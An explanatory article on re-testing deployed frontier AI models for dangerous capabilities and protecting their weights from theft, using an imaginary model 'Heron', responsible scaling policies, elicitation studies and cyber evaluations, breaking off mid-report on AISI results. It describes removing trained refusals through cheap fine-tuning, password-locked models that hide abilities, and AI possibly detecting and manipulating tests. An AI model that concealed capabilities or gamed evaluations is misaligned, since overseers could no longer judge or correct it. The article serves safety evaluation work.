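# Re-testing released frontier AI models every three months, and defending them against theft

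## What is re-tested, what is guarded, and why the two belong together

In AI safety, re-testing means repeating a dangerous-capability test on a model that the public already uses. Such a test checks whether the model could give someone serious help with catastrophic harm, such as a biological weapon or a large cyberattack. Developers of frontier models (those at or near the highest general capability of their time) run these tests before release. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised in its first *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) to run them every three months as well. In May 2024, *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* described this as re-testing the company's most capable model to account for improvements in fine-tuning, the further training of a model that already works. Anthropic has since replaced the three-month rule.

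The 2023 policy also includes a promise to protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Testing a model and protecting its weights are different jobs for different teams, but the two promises are connected. The connection is easiest to see by following one model for a few months.

### One model, from its first test to its sixth month in use

Suppose a developer builds a model called Heron. Heron is imaginary, but most of the rules its developer follows come from Anthropic's 2023 and 2025 policies.

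Heron starts out as a very long list of numbers with no useful pattern. In pretraining, the first stage, the developer runs an enormous quantity of text through the model while a program repeatedly adjusts the numbers, so that the model gets a little better each time at predicting the next piece of text. The resulting numbers are the weights. There are billions of them, as CBS News explains in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, and they represent what the model knows. They are stored as computer files, and anyone with a copy and enough suitable hardware can run and modify the model.

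The next step is fine-tuning, which changes the weights through more training on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. Heron learns in this step to follow instructions, use tools and refuse dangerous requests. Fine-tuning can cost very little compared with the training before it, and it can also remove the refusals. Anthropic judged in 2023 that someone could almost certainly remove them for less than 1% of the total cost of training.

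The developer then runs the first dangerous-capability test. Anthropic compares several methods in its 2024 reflections. Question-and-answer sets are quick to run but may not reflect real-world risk well. Trials that compare people using the model with people using a search engine give more information about misuse but take much longer. Automated tasks, which the model carries out by itself in a virtual environment, suit threats in which the model acts alone. Experts can also probe the model by hand.

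Whichever method they choose, Heron's testers work on a version without the trained refusals, because a model that refuses to discuss pathogens may still contain the knowledge. They also work on elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can. They write expert prompts, fine-tune Heron for the task, and build a scaffold, which is software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts.

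The developer then compares the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability it set in advance, at which it must have stronger safeguards in place. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The baseline for comparison is what such people could do with the online resources available in 2023, given funding and up to a year.

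There are two kinds of safeguards. Deployment safeguards govern how people use the model, and include trained refusals, automatic filters that look for dangerous requests, and bans on customers who make them. Security safeguards control who can get the weights. This follows Anthropic's 2023 distinction between deployment risks, which come from actively using a model, and containment risks, which come from merely possessing it.

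Heron scores below the threshold on the dangerous tasks, which counts as passing, so the developer may release it with the lighter set of safeguards.

The developer has established only that Heron's weights, in the hands of these testers using the methods they knew at the time, did not show the ability that the threshold describes. Eliciting the ability would have proved that Heron has it, but failing to elicit it does not prove that Heron is safe, since it may only mean that nobody found the right way to ask. Anthropic conceded in 2023 that nobody could truly put an upper bound on what a generative model can do, and added in 2024 that no clear line separates trying extremely hard to elicit a dangerous ability from training the model to have it. So the testers have to stop somewhere. Anthropic's 2023 policy put the stopping point at post-training work worth 1% of the training cost, and a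 later version replaced that figure with a general requirement to match the effort a realistic attacker would make.

Anthropic's 2025 definition of a pass included the time limit. The company had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances" in "widely accessible" methods of improving a trained model, meaning methods within reach of a moderately resourced group. A pass therefore includes a forecast of the methods other people will develop.

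When a developer releases a model like Heron, outsiders can use it, but the weights stay where they are. Customers use a website or connect their own software, and their requests go to machines run by the developer or a business partner. The developer can filter and log those requests and close accounts. CBS News reported a recent case in which Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic said it banned and reported the accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards.

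In the second month, researchers elsewhere publish a prompting method that makes models like Heron better at long, multi-step problems. The developer repeats its test in the third month with the new prompts, and Heron scores higher but stays below the threshold. In the fourth month, a free scaffold appears that lets the model search the scientific literature and check its own answers. In the fifth, the developer starts letting customers fine-tune Heron on their own data. In the sixth, the testers combine the new prompts, the scaffold and fine-tuning, and Heron crosses the threshold.

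Heron crossed the threshold because of a post-release gain, a rise in what a released model can do that comes from fine-tuning, tools, prompting or more computing time, without further pretraining. The testers who passed it before release did not necessarily make a mistake, because the methods behind the gain did not exist yet.

### The argument in five premises

Without the story, the argument for re-testing released models and guarding their weights runs like this:

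1. A released model can gain capability without new pretraining.
2. The gain can carry the model over a capability threshold before the developer would next have tested it.
3. By repeating the test, the developer can detect the gain.
4. Having detected it, the developer can act to reduce the danger.
5. The developer can act only on copies of the model that it controls.

Premises 1 to 4 are the case for re-testing. Premise 5 brings in the guarding of weights.

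The capability gain in premise 1 is a gain in what the original weights can do, or in what weights that someone has cheaply altered can do. Anthropic's 2023 definition allows for both cases, because a model needs the higher safeguards if it already has the dangerous ability or if cheap fine-tuning, scaffolding, tool use or prompting would give it that ability.

Premise 2 explains why a developer would test by the calendar. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic also had to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. That rule catches new and larger models. But in the 2025 version of the policy, Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining, and a better scaffold for a finished model would hardly change that measure. A developer with only that rule might not test Heron again until it had built a successor. Anthropic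 therefore also set a schedule in months, explaining that it did not yet have a metric for the size of these later improvements. Whether a model crosses the threshold between tests depends on how close it was when it passed and how fast the methods around it improve.

For a re-test to detect the gain, testers need methods about as good as those a capable outsider would use by then. Repeating the old test with the old prompts would mostly produce the old score. A higher score could mean that the model has gained an ability or that the first test missed one it already had. Anthropic's 2023 policy covers the second case, under-elicitation, in its instructions for released models. In both cases, whoever must act on the result faces much the same decision that day.

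Acting on a bad result can take many forms short of switching the model off. The 2023 instructions were to stop offering the model to new customers, examine existing uses for serious risks and, in an emergency, add the minimum safeguards that would let existing customers carry on. In 2025 Anthropic listed interim measures for any model that needed stronger safeguards than the company could put in place at once:

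- blocking some of the model's responses
- handing a particular subject over to a less capable model
- making the automatic monitoring more sensitive
- moving the weights to an isolated network.

If these were not enough, the company would withdraw the model or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It expected to need these steps only rarely.

A developer applies all of these measures to machines it runs or can give orders about, which is premise 5. Some of those machines are outside the developer's own buildings. Anthropic also offers Claude through other companies' cloud platforms, and its 2023 policy required contracts binding those partners to the same or similar safety measures. A developer can therefore still require protections for a copy on a partner's machine, but not for one held by somebody who has no obligation to it.

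### Where theft comes in

Go back to Heron's second month and suppose that somebody, an outside hacker or an employee, copies the weights.

The developer's filters, records and power to close accounts don't apply to a stolen copy, because they depend on separate programs on the developer's machines. The trained refusals are in the weights, so they are copied too, but the thief can remove them with a little fine-tuning and then fine-tune the model further for any purpose. At first the stolen copy is no more dangerous than the original that passed the test. When the free scaffold appears, the thief can download it like anyone else. By the sixth month the stolen copy can do, without any filters, what the developer's testers have just seen the original do.

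The developer can now withdraw Heron from every customer and delete every copy it holds, but the stolen copy will keep running. The developer can't recall that copy, whatever later tests find, and may not know it exists.

This is worse than an ordinary burglary because a developer that follows rules of this kind uses the test result to decide how heavily to guard the weights. Under the 2025 policy, a model safely below the thresholds needed a security system that could likely thwart most opportunistic attackers. Only a model that had reached a threshold, or for which the company could not rule this out, needed strong protection against organised criminals, terrorist groups and corporate spies. Heron had the lighter protection for six months because it had passed. If the developer strengthens security after the re-test, it protects only against later thefts.

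Anthropic addressed part of this problem in how it designed the test. Its 2023 policy tied the higher level to the model's underlying knowledge and abilities, regardless of its safety features, explicitly to allow for someone stealing the model and fine-tuning it. The policy also mentioned a small risk that a stolen model at that level might survive and spread by itself once post-training methods had improved. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that it left a margin in its assessments in case someone stole the model in the months after testing and built on it until it reached a threshold, but that such future effects were very difficult to estimate.

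Security also depends on re-testing. A developer with excellent security and no re-tests would protect Heron's weights from theft while its own customers used a model whose capabilities had grown beyond what its filters were designed to handle. The developer would also have no occasion to notice that the weights had become valuable enough to attract a more determined thief.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July, addresses both misuse of models and theft of their weights. The company now publishes a Risk Report, which assesses all its publicly deployed models, every three to six months. For models that could help people with basic training to make chemical or biological weapons, the policy recommends that any frontier developer make a strong argument that neither using the product nor stealing the weights will make individuals or small teams significantly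 more likely to cause catastrophe. Outsiders cannot easily tell how well developers currently guard their weights. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relays a Financial Times report, which Reuters could not verify, that places OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third of five security levels on a scale by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation.

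Openly releasing a model's weights creates the same problem as theft. Once people have downloaded the files, the developer cannot withdraw the copies, filter their use or restore refusals that users have removed, whatever a re-test shows six months later.

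## How a released model becomes more capable

The argument for re-testing assumes that a released model can become more capable without new pretraining. Experiments support this for some models and tasks. In other cases, they found little or no gain. Separating five kinds of change that people often confuse makes the results easier to interpret.

### Five kinds of change

Fine-tuning changes the released weights. The developer can do it, and so can a customer if the developer sells fine-tuning as a service. Anyone with a copy of the weights can do it without asking the developer.

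Better scaffolds and tools change the software around a model but not its weights. A model with no tools can only write text. With a terminal (a window for typing commands to a computer), it can run a program it has written, read any error messages and correct its mistakes.

Users can also use more computing time on each answer. The model can work through a problem at greater length before replying, or it can make many attempts and a program can pick the best. This takes no technical skill if the developer provides a setting for it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) describes a slider that lets paying ChatGPT users choose how much effort goes into a response.

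Better prompting can make a model more capable by changing only the words of the request. In chain-of-thought prompting, a well-known method, the request includes a few worked solutions so that the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The prompt doesn't change the weights, so the model must already have been able to reason this way. Better prompting still counts as a post-release gain, because a user who wants help with something dangerous gets the same help whether the prompt revealed the ability or created it.

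Finally, the developer may replace the model with a newer checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) and keep the old name. In August 2026 OpenAI put new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna into ChatGPT, while its coding product, Codex, kept using the July versions, so each name referred to two different models. The August release did not make the July weights more capable, and would not have helped somebody who had stolen them, though a user might well conclude that the model had improved.

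A new checkpoint therefore needs its own tests. OpenAI repeated most of its biology tests on the August versions and ran its cyber tests on nearly finished versions of them. It put both models in the same risk categories as their July versions. It skipped the tests of AI self-improvement because Sol performed much like its July version on several general evaluations.

### Measuring a gain in training compute

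Gains are awkward to compare because tests use different scales. Ten extra points on a mathematics test may be worth more or less than ten on a biology test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase a model's training compute to get the same improvement without the enhancement. The calculation has four steps:

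1. Train a model with an amount of compute C and measure its score on a test.
2. Add the enhancement, such as a tool or a prompting method, and measure the new score.
3. Estimate C′, the compute needed to train a model that reaches the new score without the enhancement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If C′ is five times C, the gain is 5. A gain of 1 means that the enhancement did nothing.

Toolformer, one of the systems they reviewed, shows how this works. Its makers took a fairly small language model and fine-tuned it to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar, a question-answering system and a translator. Training the original model had taken about 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations, which is C. The fine-tuning took about 10¹⁹ more, or roughly 0.1% of that. On tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates, Toolformer then beat GPT-3, a model that had taken about 3.1 × 10²³ operations to train.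 Since GPT-3 had no such tools and still lost, C′ must be more than GPT-3's compute:

compute-equivalent gain > (3.1 × 10²³) / (1.5 × 10²²) ≈ 20

How much tools improve a model depends on the test. On general question answering, Toolformer outperformed a model trained with about seven times as much compute, so its tools helped as much as a more than sevenfold increase in training compute would have. On translation, it did not improve significantly even though it had a translation tool, so the gain was 1, equivalent to no increase in training compute.

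Davidson and colleagues reviewed fourteen enhancements in this way. On the tests where they helped, most were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Epoch AI, a research institute that took part in the work, gave a typical range of 5 to 30 times in its summary. Where an enhancement needed fine-tuning, this usually took less than 1% of the compute used for the original training. Chain-of-thought prompting needed no fine-tuning and was worth about a ninefold increase in training compute on two mathematics tests, though the model had to write up to ten times as much text per answer. The largest gains from computing time came from repeated attempts. A small version of the programming model AlphaCode, with a million attempts at each problem, beat a version that had taken about 100 times as much compute to train but had only a thousand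 attempts.

Anthropic's 2023 policy required a new test after a fourfold increase in effective compute. A gain on a dangerous task equivalent to a fivefold increase would be a bigger step, even though nobody had trained a new model.

But these numbers are rough, and a gain of 20 on one test does not make a model as useful overall as 20 times the training would. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and relied on other people's papers, which rarely compared models from the same family and may have used tests chosen to show their methods in a good light. When extra training barely improves performance on a test, even a modest improvement equates to an enormous amount of compute. For one combination of cleaner training data and repeated attempts, the formula gave a gain of 1,200,000 on a mathematics test, and Davidson and colleagues said that some of their estimates of this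 kind seemed implausibly high. The gain also cannot be calculated if the model could not do the task at all without its tools, as with a GPT-4 system that planned chemical experiments and ran them on laboratory robots.

The survey is also nearly three years old, and developers have since built some of these methods into their own training. OpenAI, for instance, trained its open-weight model gpt-oss to use a browser before releasing it. The model's score at release therefore already includes some gain from browser use, which outsiders cannot add again.

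### How much the developer leaves for others to find

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, tried to separate the developer's improvements from those an outsider could add (METR, 2024). It used 195 fairly easy tasks, such as building a simple web server, repairing a faulty one or answering difficult questions with the help of a browser. Using the same simple scaffold, the raw pretrained GPT-4 succeeded on 5% of the tasks, and the version OpenAI was offering in June 2023 succeeded on 30%.

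That is a large gain from post-training, but little of it bears on whether a model becomes more capable after release, because it combines OpenAI's work before it first released GPT-4 in March with whatever it added in the June update, which was a new checkpoint. The more relevant figure is the later rise in success from 30% to 38%, a difference small enough to be chance, after METR built better tools, reworked the prompts, and had a second model choose the best of eight possible actions at every step. Two popular open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one with the same model, so adding more software does not always help.

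METR took this as tentative evidence that it is hard to increase a model's capability dramatically once the developer has competently trained it to act on its own. It still expected substantial room for improvement. METR did not have full access to the weights, and the tasks were not especially dangerous, so OpenAI might have left more room for improvement in the areas that matter most.

A cheaper experiment produced a larger gain. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) started with an open-weight coding model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, inside an existing scaffold for capture-the-flag challenges, hacking puzzles in which the solver breaks into a program or decodes a file to find hidden text. The test set had 36 challenges from a high-school competition, and the unmodified agent solved an average of 58% of them in a single attempt.

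They then gave an imaginary attacker eight hours on one high-end AI chip, worth less than $36, and no outside help. They measured five ways of spending that budget:

- making more attempts
- allowing more steps in each attempt
- having the model rewrite the prompt after each failure
- fine-tuning the model on its own successful solutions
- having the model redesign its own scaffold.

Only the fine-tuning changes the weights. Rewriting the prompt worked best. It raised the score by more than 40% of its starting value, which would put the agent above 80%.

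Part of this rise comes from comparing a starting score based on one attempt with an improved score that counts a challenge as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. That comparison is fair for an attacker who is studying a program on his own computer and can retry as often as he likes, but not for someone guessing at a login page that locks the account after a few failures. In that situation the agent has one chance, and Wei and colleagues found much smaller gains on a small budget. Even where the agent could retry without penalty, each extra attempt added less than the one before. Fine-tuning the agent with five passes over just 33 successful solutions improved it on new challenges, but ten passes made its attempts more alike, so retrying helped less.

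In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how they deliberately fine-tuned OpenAI's gpt-oss for harm before the company released it. They assumed an attacker with skilled staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but the model gained almost no cybersecurity ability. Its scores on professional-level hacking puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and it completed none of the attacks on simulated computer networks without hints. Other methods, including choosing the best of several possible next steps, added at most four percentage points. Repeated attempts would eventually have solved some puzzles, but the researchers estimated that a 75% success rate would take 367 attempts at each one.

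Biology scores rose substantially on many of the tests, partly because the fine-tuned model no longer refused to answer. On written questions about the stages of making a biological threat, the version meant for release scored zero because it would not answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the human expert baseline. Much of that knowledge must already have been in the weights. The browser also contributed to the higher scores. The model stayed below the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after training on examples made for that purpose. Letting it answer many times and taking the most common answer did not help either. In OpenAI's own tests, the fine-tuned model was generally a little weaker than the company's o3 model, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" level of risk.

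Wallace and colleagues suggest that $36 bought more improvement than a budget in the millions because OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to carry out tasks by itself, which left little to gain. When the model failed at hacking, the causes were usually general, such as stopping too soon or managing time poorly, and training on hacking puzzles did not fix them. This agrees with METR's finding for GPT-4. But the puzzles in the OpenAI study were also much harder, and the two teams counted success differently, so the comparison can't show whether the explanation is right. OpenAI was also judging a model it wanted to release. Its researchers acknowledged that they might have missed some capability because their training sets were small and their scaffolds simple.

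### GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses

The most striking recent example of a tooling gain comes from ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to explore to work out the controls and the goal, and then reach that goal. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two top scores for the same OpenAI model, 62.7% and 99.9%, published on the same day. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, had used two different harnesses, which are the scaffolds that connect a model to a test.

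Each game takes many turns, so it matters what the model retains from earlier ones. With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it had written. The Provider Adapter harness used features that OpenAI had designed for its own models to keep Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations, so that Astra could build on its earlier work.

The two headline scores also come from different settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much computing time the model spends thinking. It is fairer to compare them row by row:

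| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Standard harness, more thinking generally helped, although Astra did better with none than with a little. With the Provider Adapter, more thinking made almost no difference because scores were already near the maximum. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that gains from longer reasoning typically level off. The Provider Adapter run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, while the Standard run that scored 62.7% cost about $26,000.

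This is strong evidence that tooling can change a score enormously while the weights stay the same. It is weaker evidence of a gain after release, because OpenAI had already built the memory features and nothing improved between the two measurements. One could just as well say that the Standard harness, which ARC Prize uses because it treats every company's model alike, lowered Astra's score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that comparing scores from different harnesses leads to mistakes. Many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which had run on the Standard harness. On that harness Astra scored 62.7%, so part of the reported gap came from the tools rather than the weights.

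A result for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 looks more like a true post-release gain. The model's official score was 30.16%. Strands Agents then reported 99.95% for the same model using its own open-source harness. The company was testing its own product, so this result deserves less weight than the Astra figures. If the result holds up, outsiders more than tripled the model's score without changing its weights.

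The model can build some of the tools itself. In another ARC Prize experiment, Astra could run code in a protected space and wrote map readers, search programs and planners for each game. As ARC Prize says, results like these come from the model and its tools together.

Extra software was less useful in a 2026 contest on the same games. One successful entry added a lot of software to a template for gpt-oss, but ARC Prize reported that its best run came with all of these additions switched off.

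None of these scores measures danger. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the designers deliberately kept language and outside knowledge out of the games. Help with a biological weapon depends heavily on outside knowledge, such as how to handle a pathogen or why an experiment failed. The games also have fixed rules and a definite end, unlike a laboratory or a company's network. People can solve all of the games, and ARC Prize took its human baseline from about 500 members of the public not selected for skill at puzzles, so a perfect score only shows that a model can do something harmless that people can already do. A long cyberattack does resemble the games in one way, because the attacker has to remember what he has tried. It is reasonable to expect better memory to help there too, but finding out how much would require tests on cyberattacks.

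### ChatGPT agent and its "High" rating in biology

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could carry out tasks online for its users. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first OpenAI product with a "High" rating for biological risk. Under OpenAI's rules, a model gets this rating if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company's report on its tests and safeguards, presents the rating as a precaution. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice to this extent, but it could not comfortably rule this out. It also described its test results as a lower bound on what the model could do. So it switched on the safeguards that its rules require for a "High" model.

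The product combined several tools that OpenAI had previously offered separately or not at all. It could do research in many steps, operate a web browser by sight, run code in a terminal with limited access to the internet, and read a user's files in services such as Google Drive. These tools might help someone follow a difficult laboratory procedure. A few weeks later, Wallace and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's earlier work had shown that browsing substantially raised scores on biological-risk tests.

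A model with a browser may score higher because it finds the answers to test questions online, in which case the test no longer measures whether it can solve the problems. OpenAI calls this contamination, and for some tests it showed results only for models without browsing. A novice with a search engine might also find a published answer without the model's help, so a model that finds one adds less to the danger than its score suggests.

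The case supports the premise less strongly than it first appears to, because ChatGPT agent was a new model from the same family as o3, not o3 with a browser attached. Its weights and tools had both changed, and the rating applied to the combination. OpenAI later gave the same rating to gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in GPT-5, which suggests that the decision did not depend on ChatGPT agent's particular tools.

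## How to re-run a dangerous-capability test

The third premise in the argument for re-testing is that a developer can detect a post-release gain by repeating its test. Whether this works depends on what the developer repeats. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a procedure called the comprehensive assessment, which covered both existing and new models. Anthropic replaced it in February 2026. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it could not yet specify in much detail which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold, so the 2025 text is still the better guide to the steps.

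### The steps

Suppose that Heron, the imaginary model, is due for a re-test in its sixth month of use.

The testers begin by writing threat models, which describe who might use Heron to cause harm and how. Anthropic listed four parts of a threat model: the people involved, the route they would take, the kind of harm, and the bottleneck, which is the step where they need the model's help. One threat model for Heron might describe a small group with undergraduate training who have found published instructions for growing a pathogen but can't work out why their attempts fail. Anthropic had to make a compelling case that it had covered the most likely and most serious threat models and omitted none that carried substantial risk. Heron's testers can't simply reuse their list from six months earlier, because a new tool may have removed one bottleneck and left a different step as the hardest.

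Next they choose tasks that require the skills needed at each bottleneck. Anthropic wanted strong evidence that the model lacked those skills, and an explanation of the results. It also wanted testers to check during the test that the scores reflected the model's ability and not a fault in the test. If Heron has to break into a program that has already crashed, it will score zero however good it is at hacking.

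As in the first test, the testers need a version of Heron without its trained refusals, which Anthropic calls "helpful-only". Under the 2025 policy, testers were to allow for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. But Anthropic does not always use a helpful-only version. In three cybersecurity tests that went wrong in 2026, it left off the filters but the models still had their safety training. Such a model might refuse part of a task it could do, so testers should report which safeguards they removed.

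The next step is elicitation. Anthropic required at least basic fine-tuning, so that the model followed instructions, used tools and refused as little as possible. Beyond that, the researchers had to match the effort of a realistic attacker. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, lists three ways attackers differ: technical skill with elicitation, knowledge of the subject, and access to computing power. Attackers use subject knowledge both to write good prompts and to judge the answers. A chemist with one laptop would get different things out of Heron than a team of programmers who know no chemistry, so one level of elicitation can't represent both.

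The last step is to forecast how much widely available elicitation methods might improve before the next round, and how the model would then perform on the same tasks. Anthropic's testers had to estimate both informally. Anthropic called these open research questions and hoped to make the forecasts good enough to rely on. At a re-test, the developer can check its previous forecast only if it runs the old tasks again.

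Anthropic aimed to finish testing and reach a decision within about a month. The testers reported their findings to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, and these two decided whether the model was far enough below the threshold. If the company could not show that it was, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. Weak elicitation was therefore a serious problem, because it could make an unsafe model appear to meet the standard of proof.

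### Whether elicitation finds hidden ability

A low score is reassuring only if the testers would have found the ability had it been there. This is hard to check with an ordinary model because nobody knows the full extent of its abilities. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) solved this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by hiding abilities in models and then trying to recover them.

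In their programming experiment, the researchers trained a capable model with about seven billion weights to answer as well as it could when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate the poor answers of a much smaller model. They then tried to restore the good answers without the password, by fine-tuning. Because they knew how well the model did with the password, they could measure how much of its ability each method recovered. They did the same for mathematics, multiple-choice questions, finding mistakes in code, and an artificial exercise in applying simple functions one after another.

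They also needed to distinguish eliciting an ability from supplying it. They defined a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, excluding prompts that provide the ability themselves. For example, it is reasonable to ask a model to translate French as a professional would, but not to paste a French-English dictionary into the prompt.

Fine-tuning worked very well when the researchers had good examples to train on. A single worked example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks that needed a long answer, and 512 examples did little better than four. So few examples could hardly have taught the model to program, so the fine-tuning must mostly have brought out what it already knew. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains little information. Training on examples from one subject usually unlocked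 performance on the others too, even when the researchers had given each subject its own password.

Greenblatt and colleagues got worse results when they trained the locked models on poorer answers from a weaker model. The locked models did better than the weaker one but often fell far short of what they could do with the password, however many examples the researchers added. The researchers pointed out that this weakened Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, because Anthropic had fine-tuned the model on examples from an earlier Claude.

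Testers with no good examples can use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and a program rewards the correct ones. In one version, the model wrote 640 answers, the researchers trained it on the best 64, and they repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden ability at programming and finding mistakes in code. The method worked much less well for mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a small model that gave hardly any correct answers to reward.

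A tester checking whether a model could help make biological weapons may lack both good examples to train the model on and a quick way to tell which of its answers are right. The only way to be sure that a long laboratory procedure works may be to carry it out, which nobody wants to do with a dangerous pathogen. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on examples of faulty procedures, and it still did worse than the experts. The model may have lacked the ability, or the examples may have been too few or too poor to bring it out.

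The models in these experiments were small and are now old, and Greenblatt and colleagues had hidden the abilities in a simple way. Very small models trained from scratch with the lock already in place took two to four times as many examples to unlock. Greenblatt and colleagues also warned that a naturally hidden ability might be harder to find than one they had deliberately trained into a model and then locked. The experiments did not cover gains from tools or scaffolds. They support only the conclusion that fine-tuning on good examples usually recovers an ability that a model already has and that ordinary prompts miss. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, and Anthropic warns in its 2026 policy that AI may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate tests.

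Testers also miss abilities for more ordinary reasons. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its most recent tests had not used chain-of-thought prompting or best-of-N, which means generating several answers and keeping the best one. It thought the tests were unlikely to have substantially understated its models' abilities. In announcing its new policy, Anthropic wrote that these methods might have given slightly better results, but that its models were still far enough from the thresholds. The improvement could have been larger, because chain-of-thought prompting had helped a lot on the mathematics tests that Davidson and colleagues reviewed, though it might have helped much less on dangerous tasks.

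AISI's protocol is a checklist meant to prevent this kind of omission. Researchers choose a baseline and an analysis method, then run a small pilot study before the main experiment. They look for gross failures, check that the model is using its tools properly, and work through the prompting methods that might help. They also report methods that failed, so that colleagues don't waste time on them. These steps are sensible and make rounds of testing easier to compare. But AISI's announcement of the protocol gives no experimental results, so it doesn't show that researchers who follow the checklist find abilities that others miss.

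### The old test or a better one

By the time of Heron's re-test, its developer has better prompts, a better scaffold and harder tasks. It could repeat the old test exactly, or it could use the best test it now has. These answer different questions, as some invented scores show:

| When | Tasks | Elicitation | Heron's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First test | Old | Old | 20% |
| Re-test | Old | Old | 21% |
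| Re-test | Old | New | 45% |
| Re-test | New and harder | New | 25% |

If the developer only repeated the old test, it would report a rise from 20% to 21% and conclude that nothing had happened, which is expected because the weights are the same. The repeat is still useful for checking that the testing equipment works as it did before, and it would show the effect if the developer had quietly swapped in a new checkpoint.

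The new tasks are harder, so if the developer ran only the new test, it would see 25% and might think that Heron had barely improved. On the old tasks, the new methods more than doubled Heron's score. Without that result, the developer would not know how quickly outsiders were making the model more capable.

A re-test therefore needs both the old tasks and the new ones. The developer should rely most on the new tasks and the best elicitation when deciding whether Heron is dangerous today, because these come closest to what an attacker could do now. It needs the old tasks to work out how fast Heron is changing.

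Anthropic ran into a version of this problem in 2024, when it changed its tests of how well a model could work by itself. Instead of the placeholder tasks in its policy, it used tasks that it believed better measured whether a model could do work that takes an expert two to eight hours. That was probably the right choice for judging the model's ability at the time. But unless Anthropic also ran the old tasks, it could not compare the new scores directly with earlier ones.

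*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes one of AISI's main series of tests, which puts comparable results first. The series consists of self-contained hacking tasks, and AISI estimates how long each would take a human expert. From a model's results, it calculates the length of task the model can complete 80% of the time. Every model gets the same simple scaffold and the same limit of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per task. AISI acknowledges that this setup understates what frontier models can do. In its larger attack simulations, it allows up to 100 million tokens and expects performance would keep improving beyond that.

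The low limit also keeps the test from saturating, which happens when models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Without the limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a task length. Even with it, the newest models were at the edge of what the tasks could measure. Only six tasks in the series would take an expert eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, completed all six every time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed five every time, and also completed the sixth after AISI removed the limit.

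A model that scored 100% in January will score 100% in July however much it has improved, so a saturated test can't detect the gain. It also can't show that a model is safely below a threshold, because testers don't know how much harder a task the model could have managed. A perfect score still shows that the model can do the tasks, which may be all the developer needs to know if those tasks closely represent the danger.

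The remedy is to write harder tasks, and AISI is building new simulations with active defences. New tasks have no past results, but the developer can reconstruct them for a model whose weights haven't changed. Heron's testers can run the new tasks with the prompts and scaffold they used six months ago, and get the score Heron would have had at its first test. They can do this only if they kept the old prompts and software, and if the new tasks don't depend on anything that has changed since.

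### Three runs in ten, then six in ten

AISI has published results for two checkpoints of the same model on the same test, which is a useful example of a re-test. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported results on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from scouting the network to full takeover, and AISI estimates that it would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, finishing in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

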